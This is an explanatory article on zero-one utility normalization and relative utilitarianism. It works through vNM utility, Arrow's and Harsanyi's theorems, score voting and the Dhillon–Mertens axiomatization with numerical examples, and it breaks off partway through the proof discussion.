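# Zero-one utility normalization and relative utilitarianism

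## Why can different people's utilities not simply be added?

Relative utilitarianism is a rule for ranking a group's options. It puts each person's preferences on a scale from 0 for that person's worst option to 1 for the best, adds up the numbers each option gets, and ranks the options by their totals. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. It descends from the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to sum the good and the harm that an act does to everyone it affects. Bentham assumed that there were amounts of good to sum, but relative utilitarianism starts only from people's preferences, which have no built-in unit of measurement.

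### Getting numbers out of preferences

The standard way to assign numbers to preferences uses lotteries, which are probability distributions over options. Suppose a town can build a library, a park or a car park on an empty plot, and Ruth, a resident, likes the library best and the car park least. She can choose either the park for certain or a lottery that gives the library with probability *p* and the car park otherwise. She takes the lottery if *p* is 0.99 and the park if *p* is 0.01, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.6, the park has utility 0.6 on a scale where the library has 1 and the car park 0. If she were willing to give up the certainty of the park for a slim chance of the library, the park's utility would be close to 0.

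John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this works for anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and their preferences don't form cycles. Mixing the same chance of some third lottery into two others doesn't change which of them the person prefers (independence). And no lottery is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else (continuity). The resulting numbers are the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility. A lottery's utility is its expected value, which is the sum of each option's utility times its probability.

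*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a simple explanation of why people's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility. Suppose Ruth has an even chance of getting the park or the library. She finds the park exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of the library with a car park otherwise, so we can replace the park with that gamble. She now gets the library with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and a car park otherwise. The original lottery's expected utility is also 0.8, if the library has utility 1 and the car park 0. Any lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of her best option, and she prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

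The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) states the standard result that a vNM utility is unique only up to an increasing affine transformation. If *u* represents Ruth's preferences, so does *a* + *bu* for any number *a* and any positive *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. Every version of Ruth's scale has the same ratios between gaps, so the step from car park to park is always one and a half times the step from park to library. The endpoints also don't have to be her best and worst options. If someone proposes a swimming pool, and Ruth finds the library as good as an even chance of the pool or the car park, the pool goes on the old scale at 2.

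None of this matters when we consider only Ruth's preferences. But suppose there is a second person, Omar, who likes the car park best and the library least, and is indifferent between the park and a 50-50 chance of the car park or the library.

| | Library | Park | Car park | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | library |
| Omar's utility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | car park |
| Sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | park |
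| Sum, with 10 added to Omar's numbers | 11 | 11.1 | 11 | park |
| Sum, with Omar's numbers tripled | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | car park |
| Sum, with Ruth's numbers tripled | 3 | 2.3 | 1 | library |

Omar's preferences are the same in every row. When his numbers are tripled, the park is worth 1.5 to him and an even chance of the other two options is worth half of 3, also 1.5, so he is still indifferent between them. But the tripling changes the option with the highest sum from the park to the car park. Moving his zero doesn't change which option wins, because it adds 10 to every total. The choice of units can make any of the three options win, and Ruth's and Omar's preferences give no reason to choose some units over others.

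### Arrow's theorem

One response is to give up on adding utilities and look for a rule that uses only people's rankings of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow took this route in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). He assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics, so that all we can know is how each person ranks the options. He began with an old paradox about majority voting. Three voters choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war. One ranks them in that order; another ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament; the last ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament. Majority preference therefore runs in a circle, and no option ranks highest.

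Arrow wanted to know whether some other method does better. In his framework, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lays it out, the people and the options stay fixed while the preferences vary. A profile is a list of preferences, one for each person. An aggregation rule assigns to each profile a social preference, which is the ranking for the group. Arrow's conditions, in the form that has since become standard, are these:

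- The rule gives an answer for every possible profile.
- The answer is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group. (This is the weak Pareto condition.)
- There is no dictator, meaning nobody whose strict preferences the group's ranking follows in every profile.
- Take any two options and any two profiles. If each person's preference between those two options is the same in both profiles, then the group's preference between them is the same in both. (This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

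Each looks mild enough. Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule satisfies all five.

Independence is the condition people most often get wrong. The encyclopedia illustrates it with the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose there are four candidates, and a voter's first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2, and the last 1. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins with 10. The Borda count violates independence because the group's ranking of A against B has flipped, even though all three voters still rank A against B as they did before.

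No candidate left the race in this example. The condition compares two sets of preferences over the same options, and what should happen when an option drops out is a separate question. Arrow himself blurred the two by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, a case where presumably nobody's preferences change. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, separate two requirements that Arrow combined. The first is that the choice from a menu, meaning the options feasible at the moment, does not depend on preferences about options outside it. The second, which Arrow assumed without stating it as an axiom, is that the same social preference applies to every menu. The pairwise condition in the list above follows only from the two together.

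Independence of irrelevant alternatives counts every option outside the pair being ranked as irrelevant, even one that is available. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would require the group's ranking of Gore against Bush not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result holds even when everyone has vNM preferences, which include information about how the gaps between options compare. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) lists stronger versions by later authors. The town example shows why the result survives. If we look only at lotteries between the library and the car park, Ruth wants the highest possible chance of the library whether she cares a great deal or hardly at all, so her preferences over these lotteries don't show how much she cares. Strength appears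 only when the two options are compared with a third, such as the park, and independence rules out using that information. Any rule that uses it has to give up independence in Arrow's form. Relative utilitarianism does this, and its defenders replace independence with weaker conditions.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Five years after Arrow, John Harsanyi reached a far more encouraging result in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He considered only a single profile, so independence, which compares profiles, did not apply. But he also required the social preference to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, as if the group were one rational person facing lotteries.

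In the version Karni and Weymark use, the link between persons and society is strong Pareto. If everyone finds lottery *p* at least as good as lottery *q*, so does society, and if in addition someone strictly prefers *p*, society strictly prefers it as well. Pick any vNM utility for each person and for society. Then there are positive weights *w* and a constant *c* such that, for every lottery *p*,

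*u*₀(*p*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*p*) + *c*,

where *u*₀ is society's utility and the rest are the persons'. Harsanyi's own Pareto condition covered only cases where everyone is indifferent, and with that alone some weights could be zero or negative.

Surprisingly, addition follows from premises that don't involve it, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show this with almost no algebra. Suppose Ruth and Omar are each to get a piece of fruit, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale from coconut to banana, an apple is worth *r* to Ruth and a strawberry is worth *s* to Omar. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ruth an apple and Omar a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ruth an apple and Omar a coconut, and tails gives Ruth a coconut and Omar a strawberry. In both tosses, Ruth has an even chance of an apple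 or a coconut, and Omar has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto society is too.

We can set society's utility at 0 for two coconuts and 1 for two bananas. Since the two coin tosses have equal expected utility, society's utility for apple-and-strawberry must equal the sum of its utilities for apple-and-coconut and coconut-and-strawberry. If Omar has a coconut either way, only Ruth has anything at stake, so society's preferences match hers. To her, an apple is as good as a chance *r* of a banana, so society's utility for apple-and-coconut is *rw*, where *w* is its utility for Ruth having a banana while Omar has a coconut. The same reasoning for Omar gives *sv*, where *v* is society's utility for Omar having a banana while Ruth has a coconut. Society's utility for apple-and-strawberry is therefore the weighted sum *rw* +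 *sv*.

So the adding comes from the arithmetic of probability, but the weights do not. The number *w* is how good society judges it to be for Ruth to get her favorite while Omar gets his least favorite, and nothing in the argument bears on that judgment. In the empty plot example, a society that weights Ruth and Omar equally, on the scales in the first two rows of the table, builds the park. One that gives Omar three times Ruth's weight builds the car park, and one that does the reverse builds the library. All three societies satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. The result can always be rewritten as an unweighted sum by absorbing each weight into the unit of that person's utility, but choosing those units still means choosing the weights.

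Harsanyi compared the situation to decisions under uncertainty, where a rational person has to act as if assigning probabilities to hypotheses even when the evidence is thin. In the same way, a society that meets his conditions acts as if it were comparing people's utilities. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know which comparison to make. Because the theorem concerns one profile of preferences at a time, the weights may also change whenever preferences do. Börgers and Choo point out that a planner could therefore meet Harsanyi's conditions while giving almost no weight to people whose preferences the planner considers in bad taste or, to protect minorities, extra weight to people whose preferences are unusual.

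A smaller problem is that the weights may not be unique, even for a given social preference. Suppose Omar's preferences were the exact reverse of Ruth's, so that his utility was always 1 minus hers. Then weights of 3 for Ruth and 1 for Omar would produce the same social preference as weights of 5 and 3, because only the difference between the weights would affect the ranking. A condition called Independent Prospects excludes such cases. It requires that for each person there are two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. Ruth and Omar, as the table describes them, satisfy it. Omar is indifferent between the park and an even chance of the other two options, and Ruth prefers the park. Ruth is indifferent between the park and a 0.6 chance of the library with the car park otherwise, and Omar prefers the park. One can then vary one person's utility while holding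 everyone else's fixed, and see how much society's utility changes. Once the utility functions are chosen, each social preference therefore corresponds to exactly one set of weights. Independent Prospects makes it possible to work out the weights from a social preference that one already has, but it does not help in choosing a social preference.

### Is it welfare that the theorem adds up?

Sen raised a different objection in 1976, which John Weymark later formalized. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, but a vNM utility represents preferences and may not measure welfare. It is convenient because its expected values rank lotteries correctly, but the cube of Ruth's expected utility would rank every lottery the same way. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes the objection as a mismatch between von Neumann–Morgenstern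 theory, which is about order, and Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion, which requires utilities whose differences are meaningful.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a case in which adding vNM utilities ranks options differently from adding welfare. Suppose welfare can be measured and compared between people, and everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. One option gives two people 5 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Both options total 10 units, so a utilitarian ranks them equally. The sums of vNM utility are about 4.5 and 3.2, so an equally weighted Harsanyi sum favors the equal split. This ranking is prioritarian, meaning that it gives more weight to a gain when it goes to someone worse off, and Harsanyi's theorem is just as compatible with prioritarianism as with utilitarianism. To rule out prioritarianism, one must also assume that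 vNM utility increases linearly with welfare. But then a decent amount of welfare for certain would be no better for a person than an even chance of double or nothing, which is hard to believe.

Harsanyi dismissed Sen's terminology as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Hilary Greaves offers him a better defense in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably didn't refer to any one precise quantity, so there was no independent scale that vNM utility had to match. On this view, Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make a vague word precise, and the dispute is about semantics. Someone who thinks that pleasure comes in definite amounts will not accept this. But Greaves concedes the point that matters for relative utilitarianism. Even if each person's vNM utility does track that person's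 welfare, Harsanyi has established at most a weighted sum, because scales built separately for each person don't determine how one person's units compare with another's.

If welfare levels were comparable, impartiality could determine the rate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if it makes no moral difference who has which level of welfare, then everyone's utility has to go on the same scale. But to put Ruth's and Omar's utilities on the same scale, we have to know when they are equally well off, and their preferences over lotteries don't contain this information. If we have only those preferences, we need another way to set the weights.

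## What does scaling everyone from zero to one do?

Relative utilitarianism sets the weights by making everyone's scale the same length. Take any vNM utility *u* that represents a person's preferences, and let min *u* and max *u* be its values at the person's worst and best options in a stated set. The person's normalized utility for an option *x* is

*v*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*).

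The subtraction puts each person's worst option at 0, and the division puts their best at 1. Society then ranks options by the sum of everyone's *v*. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) defined the rule under this name.

It makes no difference which of a person's vNM utilities we start from. If we replace *u* with *a* + *bu*, the *a* drops out of both subtractions and the *b* cancels in the division. Tripling Omar's numbers made the car park win when we added raw utilities, but here it triples both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the park still wins with 1.1. The formula also covers lotteries. A lottery's normalized utility is the expected value of *v*, which can't be higher than the best option's or lower than the worst option's, so including lotteries doesn't change the ends of the scale.

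The bottom of the fraction is the person's range. If we write *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on for the ranges, the sum of normalized utilities equals

*u*₁(*x*)/*r*₁ + *u*₂(*x*)/*r*₂ + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)/*r*ₙ − a constant,

where the constant collects the minimums and is the same for every option. So the rule is a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi's theorem allows, and each person's weight is 1 divided by their range. Harsanyi left the weights open, and relative utilitarianism fills them in using only the preferences themselves.

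### An example with three people

Suppose three people have to choose among options *a*, *b* and *c*.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, raw | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Person 2, raw | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Person 3, raw | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Raw sum | 10 | 50 | **104** | |
| Person 1, normalized | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2, normalized | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 3, normalized | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
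| Normalized sum | 1 | **1.9** | 1.8 | |

Option *c* has the highest raw sum, 104 points, of which 100 come from person 2. If we moved from *c* to *b*, person 2 would lose 60 points, while the other two would gain only 5 and 1. After scaling, person 2 loses 0.6 and the others gain 0.5 and 0.2, so *b* wins by 0.1.

Multiplying person 1's numbers by 100 does not change person 1's preferences, but the raw sums become 1,000, 545 and 104, so *a* wins. The normalized sums do not change.

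The gaps within each person's scale still matter. If person 2's normalized utility for *b* fell from 0.4 to below 0.3, *c* would win, even though nobody's ranking of the three options had changed. Scaling removes only the overall size of a person's numbers, which is harmless if that size was arbitrary. But if the raw numbers measured welfare in a common unit, person 2 would have far more at stake than person 3, and critics call the rule unfair for ignoring such differences.

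For someone who is indifferent among all the options, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Peitler and Schlag assign such a person 0 for every option. Any other constant would work too, since it would add the same amount to every total. Börgers and Choo exclude these people by assumption and remark that one could arguably drop them from the analysis anyway. Either way, if person 3's raw numbers shrank to a millionth of their size, the scaled numbers would still run from 0 to 1, but the range would jump from 1 to 0 once the differences disappeared altogether.

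### What a normalized utility of 0.8 means

Person 3's 0.8 for option *c* has the same meaning as Ruth's 0.6 for the park. Person 3 finds *c* exactly as good as an 80% chance of *b* and a 20% chance of *a*. Whenever a person's normalized utility for an option is *p*, they find that option exactly as good as a gamble that gives their best option with probability *p* and their worst option otherwise.

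We can therefore build anyone's scale as we built Ruth's, without using the word "utility". According to Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook, this takes at most *m* − 1 questions for *m* options, one to get the ranking and the rest to find the probabilities that match the options between best and worst. In one of Bonanno's examples, two of the five options tie in the middle and two tie for last, so after the ranking, a single question about probability is enough. The answer, 0.4, completes the scale.

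The totals are also sums of probabilities. Option *b* gets 1.9 because person 1 finds it as good as a 50% chance of their favorite, person 2 finds it as good as a 40% chance, and it is person 3's favorite, which counts as 100%. If each person got their own gamble instead of *b*, the expected number of people who got their favorite would be 1.9. The group gets only one option, so these gambles can't be run side by side. But relative utilitarianism ranks options as if by this expected number, and it treats a percentage point of one person's chance as worth the same as a percentage point of anyone else's.

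Karni and Weymark use the same probabilities to define how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The strength is the difference between the two normalized utilities, which is how much more chance of the best option a lottery needs to match the preferred option than to match the other. By this measure, person 2 prefers *c* to *b* with a strength of 0.6, and person 1 prefers *b* to *c* with a strength of 0.5. Karni and Weymark see a similarity to a remark by von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it plausible to use such a probability to compare a person's preference for one option over a second with the same person's preference for the second over a third.

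Comparing one person's 0.6 with another's 0.5 is a much bigger step, and Karni and Weymark say that it is a normative judgment. Their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle, not scientific demonstration.

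Fixing the endpoints of the scale also leaves the Sen–Weymark dispute open. A cautious person's middling options get high scores, and people can still disagree about whether that caution should count as caring more about those options.

### Majority voting and score voting

With two options, relative utilitarianism is majority voting. Everyone who prefers *x* to *y* gives *x* 1 and *y* 0, and everyone with the opposite preference does the reverse. Each option's total is then the number of people who prefer it, so the option with more supporters wins. Being indifferent has the same effect as abstaining. Strength of preference doesn't count, so a person who strongly prefers *x* and a person who barely prefers *y* cancel out.

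With three or more options, the rule resembles the Borda count. For three options without ties, rescaled Borda points give a voter's first choice 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0. Relative utilitarianism keeps the 1 and the 0 but bases the middle option's score on the person's preferences over gambles. Ruth's park gets 0.6 and person 3's option *c* gets 0.8, whereas Borda would give both 0.5.

Score voting, also called range voting, is even closer to relative utilitarianism. As Peitler and Schlag describe it, each voter gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If every voter reports their normalized utilities, score voting produces the same totals and winner as relative utilitarianism.

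But voters don't have to use the full scale. Someone who gives scores only between 0.4 and 0.6 uses a fifth of their available influence. Someone who does use the full scale can still exaggerate. In the three-person example, person 2 wants *c*, and *b* is narrowly ahead. If person 2 reports 0 for *b* instead of 0.4, the total for *b* falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and *c* wins with 1.8. The false ballot looks normal because it still runs from 0 to 1. Person 3 could retaliate by giving *c* a 0, and then *b* would win again. Relative utilitarianism as a ranking takes people's preferences as known, so these are problems with applying it by asking people, not flaws in the ranking itself.

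### Where the idea came from

The idea is about as old as modern social choice theory. Arrow discussed and rejected it in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, crediting the suggestion to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan. His objection used three people and three options. For two of the people, *x* has utility 1, *y* has 0.9 and *z* has 0. For the third, *y* has 1, *x* has 0.5 and *z* has 0. The sums are 2.5 for *x* and 2.8 for *y*, so *y* wins, even though two of the three people prefer *x*. Everyone agrees that *z* is the worst option, so Arrow thought that removing it should make no difference. But without *z*, rescaling gives *x* 1 and *y* 0 for the first two people and the reverse for the third, so *x* wins by two to one.

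Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed a different scale in 1952. They suggested that each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels of preference, and that moving up one level should count the same for everybody. Someone who can tell 20 levels apart therefore has about twice the range, and about twice the potential influence, of someone who can tell 10 apart. A year later, Clifford Hildreth proposed setting the scale by two reference conditions that everyone ranks in the same order. These needn't be anyone's best or worst, so other options can land above 1 or below 0, and adding options doesn't change the scale. But this method requires finding two such conditions and explaining why the gap between them should matter equally to everyone.

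Arrow moved some way toward the other side in a chapter he added to the second edition of his book in 1963. He had argued that comparisons between people must rest on their preferences to have any empirical meaning. He now wrote that such comparisons must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because strength of preference shows only in comparisons with other options. Dhillon and Mertens open their abstract with this passage, and they more or less build their project on its conclusion.

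Philosophers were mostly unpersuaded. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that a society would score higher under the "zero-one rule" if it taught people to have simple desires, because such people are easier to bring close to 1. By the early 1970s, the formula and two of the main objections to it were in print, but nobody had yet derived the rule from axioms.

### Why computer scientists assume it

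Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods often assume normalized utilities without much comment. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collected the reasons they give. Their usual assumption, called "unit-sum", differs slightly from zero-one scaling because it requires each person's utilities for all the items to add up to 1.

The difference can change the ranking. On the unit-sum scale, Ruth's 1, 0.6 and 0 become 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and Omar's 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The park still ranks first, with about 0.71, but the car park now beats the library by 0.67 to 0.625, while zero-one scaling leaves them tied at 1. Ruth loses influence because she likes the park more than Omar does, so her utilities have a larger sum and are divided by a larger number. Sen compared the two methods in *Collective Choice and Social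 Welfare* (1970). Zero-one scaling gives everybody the same maximum and unit-sum scaling gives everybody the same average, and he didn't think either was noticeably fairer.

Several of the reasons Aziz lists for normalizing are about arbitrary units. Without normalization, people have an incentive to scale up their own numbers. If a rule divides goods to maximize the sum of reported utilities, a person who reports the highest number for every item gets everything. Another reason is that we may care less about how much utility someone gets than about what fraction of their own maximum they reach. The numbers can also be read as how certain a person is of liking each item. Fairness is another reason, since giving each voter a total of 1 to spread over the alternatives is like giving each voter one vote.

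Most of these reasons support normalization in general. Unit-sum and zero-one scaling, for example, both protect against a change of units. Only fairness seems to bear on what should be equal, but as Sen's comparison suggests, "equal say" is too vague to determine whether that should be the maximum or the average.

A more technical reason to normalize is to get guarantees about voting rules that use only rankings, as many do. Researchers measure how much utility such a rule can lose by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio between the highest possible sum of utilities and the sum the rule achieves. Without limits on utilities, this ratio can be arbitrarily large. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer one option and 49 prefer another. The rankings are the same whether the 49 care slightly or a billion times more, so majority voting can miss almost all of the available utility. Normalization limits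 the ratio in such cases. Aziz calls this justification somewhat "self-serving", since it amounts to choosing an assumption in order to get good theorems.

He then finds a better use for it. Suppose an outcome achieves at least a fraction *α* of the highest possible sum of normalized utilities. Then no other achievable outcome, after we multiply everyone's utility in it by *α*, still leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off than in the first outcome. If one did, *α* times its sum would be greater than the first outcome's sum, so its own sum would be greater than the highest possible. In the three-person example, *c* gets 1.8 out of a possible 1.9, or about 95%, so no option or lottery can give everyone at least 1.06 times the utility they get from *c*.

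This conclusion no longer depends on comparing people, because rescaling one person's utilities multiplies both sides of that person's comparison by the same constant. One can therefore prove the guarantee with normalized utilities and apply it to people whose real scales are unknown. The guarantee still depends on where each person's zero is, because adding a constant changes ratios. The zero of a vNM utility is as arbitrary as its unit, so "1.06 times" has to mean 1.06 times the person's gain over their worst option.

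## How do Dhillon and Mertens derive the rule from Arrow's axioms?

Dhillon and Mertens proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a modified list of Arrow's conditions. They circulated the theorem as a discussion paper in 1993 and published it in 1999. They describe the list as a weakened version of Arrow's, which is true mainly of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their replacement no longer requires society to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Some of their other conditions are stronger than Arrow's. They require a social preference over lotteries that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, rather than just a social ranking of options, and they require the rule to treat everyone alike, rather than just ruling out dictators.

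### What Arrow's condition rules out

Dhillon and Mertens open their article with a passage from Arrow that presents a choice. If Alice prefers *x* to *y* and Bob prefers *y* to *x*, we can either use their comparisons with other options to judge whose preference is stronger or keep Arrow's condition.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example in which Alice's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and *h*, and Bob's are 0, 1 and *h*. If *h* is 0.01, the third option is almost as bad for each of them as their worst option, and if *h* is 0.99, it is almost as good as their best. Each person ranks the options in the same order either way, so Arrow's condition requires society's ranking to stay the same too. Relative utilitarianism gives the options totals of 1, 1 and 2*h*, so the third option moves from last to first as *h* passes 0.5.

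Economists have proposed other ways to relax the condition. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, also complains that the condition makes voting rules insensitive to the strength of voters' preferences. Peitler and Schlag describe his approach as letting society's ranking of two candidates depend on how many others a voter places between them. This doesn't require lotteries, but the number of candidates in between is a crude measure of strength. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, warn that without Arrow's condition, comparisons between people can emerge as a by-product of a voting procedure, and that the resulting ranking is unlikely to be a good guide to social welfare. They think a more meaningful comparison is possible when the options have more structure, for example when risk is explicit and society's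 preferences follow expected utility, which is the setting Dhillon and Mertens use.

### Independence of redundant alternatives

An option is redundant if every person is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the remaining options. Suppose each person's preferences over lotteries on some subset of the options are the same in two profiles, and every option outside the subset is redundant in both, given the options inside it. Independence of redundant alternatives then requires society's preferences over those lotteries to be the same in both profiles.

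To see what this forbids, add a community hall to the options for the empty plot.

| | Library | Park | Car park | Hall, before | Hall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Omar | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

At first, Ruth and Omar both find the hall as good as an even chance of the library or the car park. Then they both change their minds and find it as good as a 30% chance of the library and a 70% chance of the car park. The hall is redundant both times, so under the axiom the change must not affect how society ranks the library, the park and the car park.

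Relative utilitarianism passes this test because the library and the car park tie at 1 both before and after the change. Unit-sum scaling fails because the winner changes. Before the change, it divides Ruth's utilities by 2.1 and Omar's by 2, and the car park beats the library by 0.50 to 0.48. After the change, it divides them by 1.9 and 2.2, and the library wins by 0.53 to 0.45. A redundant option is never anyone's only best or only worst option, so changing it can shift a person's average utility but not their maximum or minimum. The axiom therefore gives a reason to equalize people's maximums rather than their averages, which a general appeal to "equal say" could not do.

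Independence of redundant alternatives permits many changes in the group ranking that Arrow's condition forbids. If Ruth came to value the park at only 0.4, its total would fall from 1.1 to 0.9, and it would drop from first place to last. Arrow's condition doesn't allow this, because she and Omar would each still rank the library, the park and the car park as before. The weaker axiom does, because the park isn't redundant. With Ruth's original values, the axiom also doesn't apply to the hall if it is worth 0.5 to Ruth and 0.4 to Omar. Each of them values some lottery over the other three options exactly as much as the hall, but no single lottery matches the hall for both, because every such lottery gives them a total of at least 1 and the hall gives them only 0.9. Stronger axioms cover such cases too.

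According to Börgers and Choo, Dhillon and Mertens motivate the axiom by arguing that when people change their minds about a redundant option, society can still give them the same combinations of utilities. If those combinations are all that matters for welfare, the change should make no difference.

They may not be all that matters. Suppose two friends are choosing one of ten films. One loves comedies and hates horror, the other has the opposite tastes, and neither cares which film they see within a genre. The axiom requires the rule to rank a given comedy and a given horror film the same way whether the other eight are all comedies or all horror films. Someone might think that a person with nine films to enjoy should give way to a person with only one. The axiom rules this out, because the extra films are duplicates.

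### The remaining axioms

According to Brandl, the 1999 theorem uses seven axioms: monotonicity, non-triviality, no ill will, continuity, independence of redundant alternatives, individualism and anonymity. Peitler and Schlag add that Dhillon and Mertens also assume, without saying so, that the same social preference applies to every menu. They call the original proof intricate. Brandl's paper is mainly about people who disagree about probabilities, but when everyone agrees about them, its main theorem becomes a close relative of the 1999 one, with fewer axioms and a proof that is easier to follow. In that version, the axioms besides independence of redundant alternatives are these:

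- Individualism: if everyone is indifferent among all the options, so is society. This excludes a rule that always counts one extra, invisible citizen with fixed preferences.
- Monotonicity: suppose society is indifferent between lotteries *p* and *q* while one person is indifferent among all options. If that person acquires preferences and nobody else changes, society now ranks *p* and *q* as that person does.
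- Anonymity: if people swap preferences with each other, society's preference stays the same. This excludes counting one named person twice.
- Continuity: small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in society's, in a special sense that allows for ties.

Brandl's monotonicity is stronger than Dhillon and Mertens's condition of the same name, and it also replaces the axioms of non-triviality and no ill will. Roughly, non-triviality excludes a society that never prefers anything, and no ill will excludes one that opposes a person's wishes when nobody else cares. Monotonicity needs careful wording because Dhillon and Mertens proved in 1997 that a strong form of it conflicts with the Pareto condition.

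Brandl's proof needs at least three people and four options because it uses three people with independent preferences. Whether the result holds for two people or three options is an open question. In *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) states a related theorem with the same minimums. Börgers and Choo report errors in the statement and proof of the version published in 1998, and they don't know whether the errors can be repaired. Dhillon's theorem covers only profiles in which people's utilities can vary in more than two independent directions. Dhillon compares it to Kenneth May's theorem, which derives majority rule between two options from a few simple conditions.

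These theorems don't cover every profile. Peitler and Schlag note that Dhillon and Mertens don't say how society ranks options when some people have identical or opposed preferences. Brandl leaves out only the profiles in which any two people have either the same preferences or exactly opposite ones. Even if everyone has the same preferences, Brandl's axioms allow society to be indifferent among all options, or to prefer the reverse of what everyone wants. Monotonicity can't prevent this because it applies only to ties. If everyone else already shares Ruth's preferences and society follows them, Ruth is indifferent between any two lotteries that society is indifferent between, so she has no tie to break.

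That gap is easy to close by requiring that adding a person who is indifferent among all options not change society's preference. With such a person included, not every pair of people has the same or opposite preferences, so the theorem applies. When everyone agrees, assuming the Pareto condition directly would also be enough.

### From the axioms to equal weights

The proof first recovers Harsanyi's weighted sum. Suppose everyone is indifferent between *p* and *q*. If nobody had any preferences, society would have none either, by individualism. As people's actual preferences are added one at a time, society remains indifferent between *p* and *q* by monotonicity, because each person is indifferent between them. Society is therefore indifferent whenever everyone is, so by Harsanyi's theorem its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Ruth's weight is positive because, when only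 she has a preference between two lotteries, society is indifferent between them before her preferences are added and agrees with her afterwards.

Once everyone's utilities are on the zero-one scale, each person has a positive weight in each profile. At this stage, the weights can depend on the whole profile. The remaining step is to show that, in every profile, everyone has the same weight.

Independence of redundant alternatives limits what the weights can depend on. Each option can be plotted as a point, with Ruth's utility on the horizontal axis and Omar's on the vertical axis. Lotteries fill in the area between the points. In the town, this area is a triangle with the library, the park and the car park at its corners, and the hall lies on one edge. Dhillon proves that, if society is indifferent whenever everyone is, the axiom holds exactly when the weights depend only on the shape of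 this area, so the options' names and the number of duplicates don't matter.

Two people's weights could still differ because the shape is lopsided. Brandl adapts an example from Dhillon and Mertens in which the rule uses the point where the product of everyone's utilities is highest. Each person's weight is the product of everyone else's utilities at that point. In the town, the point is the park, so Ruth's weight is 0.5 and Omar's is 0.6. The car park then beats the library by 0.6 to 0.5, although they would tie if the weights were equal.

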